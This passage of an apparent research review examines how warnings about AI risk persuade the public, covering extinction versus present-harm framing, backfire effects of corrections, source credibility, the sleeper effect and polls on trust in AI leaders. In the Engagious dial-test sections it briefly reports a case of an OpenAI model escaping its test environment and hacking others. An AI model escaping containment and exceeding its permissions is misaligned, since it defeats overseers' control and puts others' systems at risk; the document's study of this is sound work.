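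Supporters of the extinction message can add that a campaign tends to get the law it asks for. If the public hears only about chatbots and children, a legislature may pass age limits and consider the matter closed, a danger that Trippenbach and colleagues concede. The essay that argues against leading with extinction reports that a three-person team at the campaign group ControlAI used that message to win public support for AI safety measures from more than a hundred parliamentarians. A meeting with a legislator leaves more time for argument than a poster or a headline does.

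Warnings about extinction also don't seem to draw much attention away from AI's present harms. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* takes Hoes and Gilardi's result as a sign that one fear about AI usually adds to another. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines each premise of the argument that talk of extinction is a distraction. It finds that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the surge of investment in AI than talk of extinction, but grants that executives who resist regulation while promising to regulate themselves could divert attention from present harms.

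The evidence so far suggests that present harms are the better opening for a campaign that needs many people to act, and that warnings of extinction can work with a small audience that has time to listen and the power to act. The claim about extinction is less certain because ControlAI's success is a single case with no comparison. Some communication researchers would change both messages. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) advises moving away from stories of inevitable harm and explaining how people can design AI to serve the public.

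A campaign can also use both messages in turn. In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious played messages to groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who registered their reactions on a dial. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that one sequence built support for safety rules in all the groups. It began with jobs, data centres, children and privacy, then described a recent case of an OpenAI model escaping its test environment and hacking others, and then turned to future catastrophes. Tests on such small groups cannot show whether the reverse order would have done worse. In the experiments on opposing frames, the later message usually had more influence, which casts doubt on the dispute's assumption that the opening matters a great deal. Warnings about extinction and jobs do not even contradict each other, as those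 frames did.

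## Whether warnings and corrections backfire

A warning about AI could backfire, moving people away from the view it argues for. Campaigners who disagree about which danger to mention first still assume that a warning makes people more worried. People use "backfire" for at least four different results, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

| What people call backfire | What it would look like after a warning about AI |
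|---|---|
| Belief moves the wrong way | Readers think a catastrophe less likely than they did before |
| Belief changes as intended, but intention worsens | Readers think a catastrophe more likely, but are less willing to support a safety law |
| One group moves the wrong way while the average rises | Most readers worry more, but supporters of one party worry less |
| Opponents organise in response | Companies or politicians start a campaign against the warning |

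Most of the experiments have used corrections, which tell people that something they believe is false. People warned about a new technology usually have less to defend, because few are already sure it is safe. If corrections rarely backfire, warnings probably rarely do either, but that is an inference.

### Weapons that were not in Iraq

The political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler made the idea that corrections can backfire famous in *When Corrections Fail* (2010). They gave students at a Catholic university in the American Midwest invented news articles in which a politician made a misleading claim. The articles given to some students, chosen at random, also contained a correction.

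In autumn 2005, 130 students read a speech by President Bush that could suggest Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction before the American invasion. Some also saw a correction describing an official report that had found no stockpiles or active weapons programme. Among the 33 conservatives, 32% of those who saw no correction agreed that Iraq had had the weapons, compared with 64% of those who saw it. Among the other students, agreement was 22% without the correction and 13% with it.

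The following spring, Nyhan and Reifler tested 197 more students. A correction of the claim that Bush's tax cuts had increased government revenue also backfired. Among 60 conservatives, 36% of those who didn't see the correction agreed with the claim, compared with 67% of those who did. But when they repeated the Iraq experiment with simpler wording, the correction made conservatives less likely to believe that Iraq had the weapons. Another correction, of the claim that Bush had banned stem cell research, persuaded conservatives and moderates and had no clear effect on liberals.

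Nyhan and Reifler's explanation is that people argue silently against unwelcome information. Someone who thinks of enough counterarguments may end up with more reasons for the original belief than before. This is plausible, but the evidence was weak, because with 33 conservatives divided between two groups, a handful of students could have produced the difference.

Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested the idea on a much larger scale in a 2019 paper. In five experiments with more than 10,000 people, they corrected claims on 52 issues, chosen because people seemed likely to resist correction, and none of the corrections backfired. *Searching for the Backfire Effect* (Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer, 2020) describes this as the largest failure to replicate the effect up to then. According to Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018), corrections made beliefs more accurate on 85% of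 the issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives. An earlier draft of the paper, which Poynter (2016) reported, covered 36 topics and found backfire on only one, the weapons in Iraq. A simpler version of that correction did not backfire.

Nyhan later changed his mind about backfire effects. In a further study that he and Reifler conducted with Wood and Porter, correcting a statement by Donald Trump about crime made beliefs more accurate among supporters of both presidential candidates. Nyhan (2021), in *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, calls backfire effects "extremely rare in practice" and complains that journalists had treated a result from two of five experiments as a general law.

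### People who change their answers anyway

Some of the reported backfire may be measurement error. When people answer the same question twice, some give a higher number the second time by chance, and a researcher who looks only at people who read a correction may attribute the increase to the correction.

Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022), in *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability*, measured how often people believe a false claim more after reading a correction. They asked 388 Americans to rate their belief in 21 false claims from 0 to 10, corrected the claims for about half of the participants, and asked everyone again three weeks later. On the average claim, 13% of the people who had read a correction raised their rating by at least two points, compared with 24% of those who had read no correction. Corrections therefore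 made such increases less common, though without a control group the 13% would have looked like backfire.

The researchers did not assign people to the two groups at random in this first experiment, but they did in a second one with 532 people, and again no claim backfired. Apparent backfire was most common for claims that people rated inconsistently between sessions even without a correction. It was not most common for claims that people considered important, although the theory of silent counterarguments suggests that it should be.

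The earlier review found the same weakness across the literature. Studies that measured belief with a single question reported backfire in 37% of cases, compared with 8% for studies that combined several questions, a method that tends to give more consistent results.

In *Correcting vaccine misinformation*, Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson (2023) repeated a 2017 experiment in which a list of vaccine myths and facts seemed to strengthen belief in the myths. They tested 380 people in Britain, compared with 120 participants in the original, asked several questions about each belief and measured beliefs again after a week. They found no backfire. Immediately after reading, 5% of people who saw the myths and facts believed the myths more strongly than before, compared with 20% of a control group who had read about medical errors and safer health care.

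### Parents who believed the correction

The best evidence that a correction can make beliefs more accurate but reduce people's intention to vaccinate comes from a trial with 1,759 American parents in the summer of 2011. Nyhan, Reifler and colleagues (2014), in *Effective Messages in Vaccine Promotion*, first measured the parents' attitudes to vaccines. About 12 days later, they gave each parent either one of four messages in favour of the MMR vaccine or a text about feeding birds. They then asked the parents about autism and side effects, and how likely they would be to give MMR to a future child.

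| Message | Clear effects compared with the bird text |
|---|---|
| Evidence that MMR does not cause autism | Less belief that vaccines cause autism, but less intention to vaccinate |
| Description of measles, mumps and rubella | None |
| A mother's story of her baby in hospital with measles | More belief in serious side effects |
| Photographs of children with the diseases | More belief that vaccines cause autism |

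Parents who read the evidence about autism mostly accepted it. Yet among the third of parents with the least favourable attitudes to vaccines, the estimated share who were very likely to vaccinate was 70% in the control group and 45% among those who read the evidence. The paper reports this difference as an odds ratio of 0.36, which means that the odds of being very likely to vaccinate (the share who were divided by the share who were not) were 0.36 times as high among those who read the evidence as in the control group. Nyhan and colleagues suspect that these parents conceded the point about autism but thought of other objections to vaccines.

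The message would have looked like a success if researchers had asked only about autism. However, only about 120 parents in the least favourable third saw each message, and intention was measured with a single question that parents answered straight after reading. Nobody checked whether their children were vaccinated.

Later studies have not settled the matter. Katie Haglin repeated a related experiment by Nyhan and Reifler, using the same methods and vaccine questions, and found no backfire. In the British study by Ecker and colleagues, none of the messages made people more hesitant to vaccinate, even in the most hesitant third. But that third had only about 25 people per message, too few to rule out a moderate fall in intention to vaccinate.

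The photographs and the mother's story resemble AI warnings more than the evidence about autism does, because they describe a danger instead of denying one. They seem to have made parents more anxious in general, including about the vaccine supposed to protect their children. If AI warnings worked the same way, a frightening account of what AI could do might also lower trust in the regulators and researchers meant to control it. But the finding is fragile, because photographs of sick children did not increase fear of vaccines in the British study.

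Messages on other subjects have occasionally made intentions slightly worse too. *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* (2026) tested short videos that warn viewers about manipulative techniques. The videos made people less confident in their ability to detect manipulation and more willing to share some manipulative posts, though these effects were typically small. *Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment*, a replication study of climate messages, found some evidence that left-wing participants became less inclined to act, but its questions may have been too unreliable to support that finding.

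### A group that moves the other way

An average change in opinion can hide a group whose opinion moved in the opposite direction. Suppose a warning raises people's estimate of the danger by 5 points among 80% of the public and lowers it by 10 points among the rest. The average rises by 2 points (0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 10), so campaign organizers who looked only at the average would miss that the warning had backfired among the other 20%.

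When researchers have found backfire, it has almost always been in a particular subgroup of the people they studied. *Social Sampling and Expressed Attitudes* describes an experiment in which Republicans became less supportive of climate policy after reading about the effects of climate change on health. But Swire-Thompson and colleagues' review shows that the subgroup differs from study to study: Republicans in one, only those with a strong interest in politics in another, and well-informed supporters of the politician Sarah Palin in a third.

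That variety is a reason for suspicion, because a researcher who checks ten separate groups, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has about a 40% chance of at least one (1 − 0.95^10). The result for the MMR parents is stronger than most because Nyhan and colleagues had predicted which group would react badly. Nyhan cites three large survey experiments by Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock as evidence against backfire effects. In those experiments, people on opposite sides of an issue tended to shift their views in the same direction when they read the same facts.

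In Kahan's nanotechnology experiment, two cultural groups moved in opposite directions, but the participants had read arguments both for and against the technology. Each group may simply have found a different side more convincing, which would be polarisation without backfire.

### Why false beliefs last

In 2015, more than ten years after the official report, 42% of Americans still believed that American troops had found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Nyhan thinks such beliefs can persist even if corrections usually work, because their effects fade, they rarely reach the people who need them, and politicians keep repeating the false claims.

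The effect of a correction can fade, as it did with the myth that Barack Obama was not born in the United States. When Obama released his full birth certificate in April 2011, the share of people who believed he was born in the country rose at once. By 2012 it had fallen back to its earlier level but not below it, so the certificate had not backfired. A campaigner who measured opinion only in 2012 would have missed the temporary rise.

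Corrections also rarely reach the people who saw the false claim. Before the 2016 election, only 3% of Americans who read a fact-checked article on an untrustworthy website also read the fact-check. Meanwhile, people kept hearing false claims from politicians they liked. When Trump disavowed the claim that Obama was born outside the United States in autumn 2016, belief in it seemed to fall, as the party-cue account predicts.

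Nyhan therefore advises spending less effort on the public and more on the people the public listens to. In one field experiment, state legislators who received letters from researchers reminding them that fact-checkers could damage their reputations went on to make fewer questionable claims. The same reasoning suggests that a warning about AI is more likely to fade than to backfire, and will fade faster if party leaders contradict it.

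### Opponents who organise

A warning can also provoke a campaign against it, even if everyone who reads it becomes more worried. Nyhan describes a process that political scientists call conflict extension, in which activists take an issue to politicians on their side and other activists in the same camp adopt it. The opposing party then takes the opposite position, and voters who follow politics divide too. He thought this could happen with genetically modified food in the United States, where most campaigners for labels were Democrats and liberals, although the public's doubts did not follow party lines.

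Merck's campaign for HPV vaccine mandates and the regulator's remark about gas stoves both met organised opposition, and news of the HPV conflict reduced support for the mandates. It is much harder to show that the original messages caused the opposition, because companies fight rules that would cost them money, however those rules are proposed. The same doubt applies to political opposition to AI warnings. Opponents may also organise because a warning is working, since few people spend money fighting a campaign that everyone ignores. Survey experiments cannot detect whether a message provokes organised opposition, because they measure only how participants respond to reading a single text.

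### Arguments about AI with replies attached

AI Impacts found what looked like backfire in its own polling. Its report *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* covers four polls of about 570 Americans in total, 500 of them in the main poll. Participants estimated how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction or leave humanity largely powerless. They then read one argument, rated how compelling it was, and estimated the likelihood again.

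At first, each argument in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* appeared with counterarguments underneath. One argument is that people will build highly capable systems whose goals conflict with human welfare, and a counterargument listed with it is that AI may not tend to have bad goals. After reading both sides, 21 people lowered their estimates of the risk, 7 raised them and 12 did not change them. Some of those who lowered their estimates had called the argument fairly compelling.

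A split of 21 to 7 would be unlikely if people were changing their answers at random, but backfire need not be the cause. The participants had also read reasons to worry less, which may have persuaded some of them. They read those reasons last, and the last message often has more influence. A study would show backfire if the argument for danger lowered people's estimates when they read it by itself.

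In the main poll, which left out the counterarguments, the arguments did not backfire overall, but they persuaded few people. 20% of people raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% kept them the same. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 points, from 24%.

Even that small rise is uncertain, because the poll, which AI Impacts calls "small and scrappy", had no group that answered twice without reading any argument. People changed their answers more often when they used a slider, probably because they could not find the same spot twice. One of the eleven texts was a sham argument, which said only that AI might contribute a great deal to making music. People rated it the third most compelling, although it did worse than most at raising estimates. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and cut their estimate from 26% to 0%.

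The argument from expert opinion did worst. The argument was that experts give substantial credence, such as 5%, to human extinction. A reader commenting on the report suggested that people may have moved their answers towards that number. If so, someone who started at 24% would have had a good reason to lower their answer, and would have been agreeing with the experts rather than rejecting them.

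### Reminders of death

Trippenbach and colleagues advise campaigners not to lead with extinction, partly because people push away reminders of death. The idea is related to terror management theory, which holds that thinking about death makes people anxious and that they cope by defending their culture's worldview and becoming more hostile to outsiders.

Nyhan and Reifler tested a version of this in their first Iraq experiment. Before reading the article, some students wrote about how the thought of their own death made them feel and what would happen to them when they died. Others answered the same questions about watching television. Writing about death had no significant effect on belief in the weapons or on how students responded to the correction, but with only 130 students, the experiment could have missed a small effect.

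The wider evidence is mixed. A 2010 meta-analysis by Brian Burke and colleagues pooled 277 experiments and found that reminders of death had a moderate effect on average. But journals are more likely to publish positive results, which can inflate such an average. Many Labs 4, published by Richard Klein and colleagues in 2022, repeated a classic experiment in 17 laboratories with about 1,550 participants. In the original, Americans who had thought about death more strongly preferred the writer of a patriotic essay to a critic of the United States. Many Labs 4 did not find that effect, even in laboratories that the original researchers had advised. Defenders of the theory reanalysed an earlier version of the data and reported an effect in part of it.

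Even if the theory is right, it does not clearly predict that people will reject warnings about AI. If thinking about death makes people defend their worldview more strongly, those who admire technology companies might reject a warning, while those who already distrust the companies might embrace it. Reading a sentence about human extinction is also different from thinking about one's own death.

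The AI studies also show little sign of people rejecting the warnings. Hoes and Gilardi's extinction headlines made a catastrophe seem more possible to readers, and the people who told Rethink Priorities why they disagreed with the extinction statement most often said that other problems mattered more. Their answers can't rule out that they were avoiding thoughts of death, because people may not know or admit that they are doing this.

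A simpler explanation for why extinction messages rarely move people to act is that readers may not see what they can do about the threat. Ecker and colleagues summarise research suggesting that frightening health messages work when people believe they can reduce the danger, for example by giving up smoking. Researchers could test whether this explains the response to AI warnings by giving two groups the same warning and telling only one group what it could do.

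### What a proper test would need

Hoes and Gilardi's randomised experiments count against a general backfire in belief, but they measured beliefs only straight after reading. A fuller test would randomly assign people to read one of four texts: a warning about AI, the warning with counterarguments, the counterarguments alone, or an article of similar length on an unrelated subject. Comparing people who read only the warning with those who read the unrelated article would show whether the warning itself backfires, and the other two groups would show what the counterarguments add.

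Researchers would need to ask about belief and intention separately, with several questions for each, and offer people a real action to take, such as signing a petition. They should also name in advance the groups they expect to react badly, and record people's politics and their trust in scientists and companies some days before the warning. A second round of questions after a month or more would show whether an early change in either direction had lasted.

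Such a test would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference *d* between two groups, a study needs roughly 16 × (*s*/*d*)² people in each, where *s* is the standard deviation of their answers. If estimates of the danger have a standard deviation of 25 points and the warning lowers them by 5, each group needs 400 people. If only a fifth of the public reacts that way, each group needs 2,000 people to include 400 who do, or 8,000 across four groups. About 12% of participants dropped out of Swire-Thompson and colleagues' second experiment within three weeks. At that rate, researchers would have to recruit about 9,100 people to keep 8,000.

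To find out whether warnings provoke organised opposition, researchers would have to randomise places instead of people. A campaign could run its advertisements first in randomly chosen areas, as Rick Perry's did in Texas, and researchers could then count the hostile advertisements, local resolutions and bills that followed in each area. National politicians would hear about the campaign wherever it began, so comparing areas would not measure their response.

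## AI company leaders and scientists as messengers

A warning can also fail without backfiring if people dismiss the person who gives it. The best-known warnings about AI have come from scientists and from the heads of companies that build it. A company head probably knows more about the technology than almost anyone in the audience, but also stands to gain or lose money depending on what the audience believes. Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied how people respond to speakers with doubtful motives.

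### Expertise and trustworthiness

In a 1953 book, Carl Hovland, Irving Janis and Harold Kelley divided source credibility into expertise and trustworthiness. Expertise is how likely the audience thinks the speaker is to know the truth, and trustworthiness is how likely it thinks the speaker is to tell it. For example, car buyers may believe that a used-car dealer knows what is wrong with a car but not trust the dealer to tell them.

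Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, tested how people respond to the same text when it comes from a source they trust or distrust. They gave students in a Yale history course a booklet of four articles, each with the name of its author or publication at the end. An article on whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine carried the name of the physicist Robert Oppenheimer in some booklets and the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* in others. Of the class, 94% had rated Oppenheimer trustworthy and 1% had rated *Pravda* trustworthy.

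Students changed their opinions toward an article's position more often than away from it, and the difference was 23.0% of cases for trusted sources and 6.6% for distrusted ones. On submarines, it was 36% for Oppenheimer and zero for *Pravda*. Students learned about equally well from both kinds of source, answering 84% and 82% of factual questions correctly, so poorer learning doesn't explain why the distrusted sources persuaded them less.

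The article on the future of cinemas did not fit the pattern, because a film-gossip columnist whom few students trusted changed slightly more opinions than *Fortune* magazine did. Only about 30 students read the article from each source, so the difference could be chance, or the columnist may have seemed to know the film business. Hovland and Weiss asked only about trustworthiness, so their results cannot show how much expertise contributed.

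A source's credibility matters most to people who are new to a subject. *The Effects of Source Credibility in the Presence or Absence of Prior Attitudes* (Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel, 2010) pooled experiments that measured opinions at least twice, with the second measurement about two weeks after the first on average. The table gives the advantage of a credible source over one that lacked credibility, in standard deviations.

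| What people started with | Straight after the message | At follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| No opinion, little or moderate knowledge | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| No opinion, a lot of knowledge | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| An opinion, little or moderate knowledge | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| An opinion, a lot of knowledge | 0.24 | 0.16 |

An advantage of 0.75 means that the average person who heard the credible source was more persuaded than about 77% of those who heard the other one. This partly supports the first-message account, since the messenger has the most influence when people have no opinion yet. But even among those people, more than half of the effect had disappeared by the follow-up. The researchers also had to guess from the subject of each experiment whether participants already had an opinion, for instance by assuming that nobody had one about an invented product. Films have given many people some opinion of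 AI, so its messengers may have had less influence than those who first described nanotechnology.

### The sleeper effect

Hovland and Weiss questioned the students again after four weeks. The net change for trusted sources had fallen from 23.0% to 12.3%, while for distrusted sources it had risen from 6.6% to 14.0%. More than half of the students could still name the distrusted sources, so the students had not simply forgotten them. Hovland and Weiss thought that when people were asked about submarines, they no longer had *Pravda* in mind and so had less reason to reject what they remembered of the article.

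A warning that people reject today because it comes from a company chief might persuade them next month through the sleeper effect, but Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues (1988), in *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects*, called that effect "notoriously difficult to obtain or to replicate". They ran a long series of experiments to find out when it occurs, and it appeared mostly when people learned after reading a message that its source was unreliable. Their explanation is that the message and the doubt about its source both lose influence, but the doubt loses it faster.

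Half-lives can show what this would look like. If a message has an initial effect *M* with half-life *m*, and the doubt takes away *D* with half-life *d*, the net effect after time *t* is

*M* × (1/2)^(*t*/*m*) − *D* × (1/2)^(*t*/*d*).

Suppose a warning would raise concern by 8 points, but doubt about the speaker initially cancels the whole effect. If the warning's effect halves every four weeks and the doubt's effect halves every week, the net increase in concern climbs to almost 4 points in the third week, then drops to 2 points after eight weeks and 1 point after twelve. In this example, the sleeper effect delays the warning's influence but doesn't make it permanent.

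*The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) pooled 72 sets of results, mostly from university students. People who had been given a reason to distrust the source became more persuaded over time by 0.08 standard deviations, but people who had read no message drifted in the same direction by the same amount. Those who had heard a trusted source became less persuaded, by 0.21. On average, the gap between trusted and distrusted sources closed mainly because the trusted ones lost their advantage. Distrusted sources did become more persuasive, by 0.25, when the reason for distrust came after the message and people were able and motivated to think about what they had read.

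Warnings from AI company chiefs rarely meet those conditions. News reports usually name the speaker in the headline, so readers who distrust the speaker do so before they reach the argument. Hovland and Weiss also expected no sleeper effect when a speaker and an opinion are so closely linked that thinking of one brings the other to mind, as may be true of Sam Altman and AI. Reminders of the speaker matter too. In a 1953 experiment by Herbert Kelman and Hovland, which Kumkale and colleagues include, some participants heard about the speaker again three weeks later, just before they gave their opinions. The credible speaker's advantage was 0.75 standard deviations among these participants and 0.02 among those who got no reminder. The public gets such reminders all the time because the heads of AI companies are often in the news.

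In the meta-analysis, messages from trusted sources were also no more persuasive than messages with no source attached. Readers seem to give an unknown author the benefit of the doubt, so a distrusted speaker may weaken a warning more than a trusted one strengthens it.

### Speaking against one's own interest

A speaker can gain trust by taking an unexpected position. Petty, Fleming and colleagues (2002) give the example of a politician addressing environmentalists, who expect the politician to support the environment to win their votes. If the politician argues the other side, listeners assume that the case must be strong enough to outweigh the wish to be elected. Research has consistently found that people trust such speakers more and find their messages more valid. In a 1966 experiment by Elaine Walster and colleagues, even a convicted criminal was persuasive when arguing that the courts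 should have more power.

A company chief who calls the company's own product dangerous seems to fit this pattern. Executives usually deny such dangers, as in 1994, when the heads of seven American tobacco companies told Congress that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Compared with that, a warning from the head of an AI company looks like an admission against the company's interest. But it looks more like advertising to people who take "dangerous" to mean "powerful".

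Bayes' rule shows where these two interpretations differ. Suppose two listeners each give a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) to the claim that AI is seriously dangerous, and both think a chief executive who knew of such a danger would warn the public 60% of the time. They disagree about how often a chief executive who knew of no danger would give the same warning. The first listener thinks only 10% of the time, because the warning would frighten customers. For this listener the warning is six times as likely if the danger is real, so belief in the danger rises to 60%. The second listener thinks 50% of the time, because the warning impresses investors. The warning is then only 1.2 times as likely if the danger is real, and belief rises to 23%.

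### Do the warnings serve the companies?

Critics who suspect that AI companies' warnings are self-serving describe several ways the companies could gain. They argue that saying a machine could end humanity implies it is extraordinarily capable, which makes it sound like a good investment. Licensing rules like those Altman asked the Senate for in 2023 would be easier for OpenAI to meet than for a start-up or for volunteers who give their software away. Talk of a future catastrophe also makes the companies look responsible and draws attention away from issues they can be sued over now, such as copyright.

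In October 2023, Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who had helped to found Google's main AI research team, said that large technology companies were spreading fear that AI could cause human extinction because they did not want to compete with freely available models. Yann LeCun, then the chief AI scientist at Meta, that month accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of trying to make regulators serve their companies' interests. Both critics had interests of their own, since Ng invested in AI start-ups and Meta was giving its models away.

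The main reply to the charge that the warnings are marketing is that they came before the products. Nick Bostrom and Stephen Hawking had no AI to sell in 2014. Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Many who signed the 2023 extinction statement were university researchers, and Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak freely. Companies also have less risky ways to impress customers than warning that their products could be deadly.

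An AI company leader's warning could be true even if the motive were selfish. A locksmith who says burglars can open an old lock may be right, even though he wants to sell a new one. But his motive is a reason to look for independent evidence.

Companies' responses to specific bills are better evidence of their motives than their speeches, because a general request for regulation commits a company to almost nothing. In 2023 *Time* magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to weaken parts of its AI law. In 2024 the company opposed a California bill that would have made developers of the largest models adopt safety plans. Anthropic criticised an early version of the same bill but said after amendments that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who by then owned an AI company, supported it. This record does not fit the theory that the whole industry uses warnings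 to get the rules it wants, but it does give people a reason to discount a warning from a company that resists binding limits.

Advertising is therefore a poor explanation for why the warnings began, but companies may still have found them useful later. Listeners can't observe motives, so the effect of a warning depends on which motive they suspect.

### Company warnings compared with a real incident

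In the first round of its dial tests, on 28 and 29 July 2026, Engagious told groups of conservatives and liberals that they should worry about catastrophic risks because Musk, Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had warned about them. Liberals found this argument fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

Before the second round in August, the researchers replaced the three names with the true story of the escaped OpenAI model, an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Future dangers that had seemed like conjecture in July now seemed plausible to them.

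The comparison is weaker than it sounds because Engagious did not assign people to the two scripts at random and gives no group sizes. Engagious also made other changes in the August script, acknowledging that the subject sounded like Hollywood science fiction and replacing a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising. Most importantly, the researchers replaced testimony with an event rather than with another speaker's testimony, and a vivid incident might have done better than a warning from even the most trusted scientist in the country.

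The conservatives' reaction is a little surprising, because Musk had campaigned for Donald Trump in 2024 and Kahan's vaccine experiment suggests that people listen more to advocates who seem to share their values. But the script presented Musk alongside Altman and Amodei, so it is unclear how conservatives would have responded to Musk alone.

Participants' doubts made little difference to the policies they wanted. In the first round, they supported all six proposed policies, including federal tests of AI systems and a way to switch them off in a crisis, whether or not they worried about a catastrophe. They were also sceptical of a rival script that promised enormous gains in health, food production and the economy. A campaign for safety rules may therefore not need the public to believe company leaders. An incident also has the advantage that people can accept it without judging an executive's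 predictions, though they still have to trust whoever reports it.

### A scientist or a journalist

*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports an online experiment with 2,142 Americans about AI's effects on the environment. It used random assignment to vary the speaker and the content separately. Some participants read that AI can save energy, for example by making buildings more efficient, and others read that it consumes as much electricity as whole countries. The text came from either a scientist or a journalist. A control group read nothing.

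Participants then rated AI's likely effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive). The control group averaged 8.5, and the table shows how far each text moved ratings from that average.

| Text | Scientist | Journalist |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps the environment | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| AI harms the environment | −28.4 | −30.4 |

Changing the content moved opinion by about 50 points, while changing the messenger moved it by at most 2. The researchers measured many other outcomes, including support for regulation, and the messenger clearly affected only one. People who read the favourable text from a scientist were about 9 points keener on an AI-enabled fridge than those who read it from a journalist. With so many outcomes, one such result could easily be due to chance.

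Messengers may still matter despite this result. The journalist was reporting scientists' findings, so readers of both versions could credit the scientists. Neither messenger was selling AI, and few people distrust scientists or journalists as intensely as the Yale students distrusted *Pravda*. A version from an AI company would have been a much harder test of whether the messenger matters. Outsiders can also check claims about AI's environmental effects more easily than predictions about extinction, where they have little to rely on except the speaker.

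### Whom people trust

Most Americans have little or no trust in the people who run AI companies. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 45% had no trust in them at all, 29% had "not so much" and 3% had a lot.

People can share the leaders' fears without trusting the leaders. In the same poll, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. If 74% distrust the leaders, at least 47% must be both concerned and distrustful. These people may have learned of the danger from someone else, or they may believe the executives' warnings but distrust them for building the technology anyway. "Trust" in a poll can mean trust to tell the truth or to act responsibly, and warning about one's own product may increase the first while reducing the second. Most people (86%) want AI companies to meet independent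 safety standards, even if this slows development, which would make sense if they believe the warning but do not want to leave the solution to those who gave it.

AI scientists also have a credibility problem, mainly over trustworthiness. In *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025) compared how a national panel of American adults rated AI scientists and scientists in general. These are the averages from February 2025, on a scale from 1 to 5.

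| Rating | AI scientists | Scientists in general | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 0.26 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 0.59 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 0.52 |

The gap in trustworthiness is more than twice the gap in competence. AI scientists got their lowest score, 2.33, on whether their work has unintended consequences. Warnings may have contributed to that, although the survey can't show it. A scientist who convinces people that AI research could end in disaster may also lower their opinion of AI researchers.

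AI scientists have one advantage over other scientists in that opinion of them hardly depends on politics. In 2025, liberals rated AI science only 0.28 points higher than conservatives did, down from 0.48 a year earlier. The gap was 0.85 for science in general in 2025 and 1.32 for climate science in 2023. Walter and colleagues conclude that AI had not yet been politicised. So although a scientist who warns about AI starts with less trust than a climate scientist, they have a better chance of being heard by both liberals and conservatives.

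A messenger's employer also seems to matter. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey that asked 2,000 American adults whom they would trust most for guidance on AI safety. AI researchers at universities came first, followed by international bodies, AI researchers at non-profits and independent technology journalists. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) adds that 69% named AI researchers or international bodies, and that AI companies and their leaders ranked much lower. The institute published the survey and had organised the 2023 open letter, so it has an interest in this ranking, but the Quinnipiac result on company leaders is consistent with it.

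University researchers' first place is consistent with the low rating for AI scientists, because people can prefer one source to all the others on a list without trusting it very much. "AI scientist" may also bring to mind someone who works for OpenAI or Google. One in five adults in Bryson Gillette's survey trusted nobody for guidance, and the figure was 30% among those who were very concerned about AI's long-term effects. The most worried people were therefore harder than average for any messenger to reach. Among the 15% who knew least about what AI can already do, company executives and engineers were as trusted as non-profit researchers. That matters for first exposure because credibility has the largest effect on people who know little.

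### Quotations without names

Agreeing with what someone says is different from trusting them. *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports a survey of almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group that opposes federal attempts to block state AI laws. Respondents saw quotations from five public figures in random order, without being told who wrote them.

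| Author of the quotation | Main point | Voters who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | People who build AI should use moral judgement and respect life | 60% |
| Josh Hawley, a Republican senator | AI harms working people and gives power to a rich elite | 44% |
| Sam Altman | AI will speed up science and greatly improve life | 38% |
| David Sacks, then White House AI adviser | The government should cut red tape so that American companies win | 35% |
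| Marc Andreessen, a technology investor | AI may be civilisation's best creation, and developing it is a moral duty | 32% |

The Pope's statement was more popular than those from the technology industry, but nobody saw the speakers' names, so the results reflect only the words. The statements also differ in more than their attitude to AI. The Pope called for justice and reverence for life, which few people would reject whatever they thought of AI. Andreessen made a sweeping claim, and almost as many people disagreed with it (31%) as agreed. Altman's statement did better, with 18% disagreeing, perhaps because it was about scientific progress. The results don't show whether people would listen to Altman when he warns of danger, because his quotation contains no warning.

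None of these surveys and experiments gave people the same AI warning from different kinds of messenger. To measure the effect of a company leader's name, researchers would have to randomly assign people to read the same warning signed by the leader, signed by a university scientist, or unsigned. If 50% agreed with the unsigned version and 42% with the leader's, the name would have lowered agreement by 8 percentage points. Hovland and Weiss had no unsigned version, and acknowledged that they could not tell whether trusted names had raised agreement or distrusted names had lowered it. The same experiment should include a statement praising AI. The leader's name should lower agreement with the warning less than with the praise if people see the warning as an admission against interest, and lower agreement with both about equally if they see both as advertising.

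## The September 2026 call for a slowdown and the response by party

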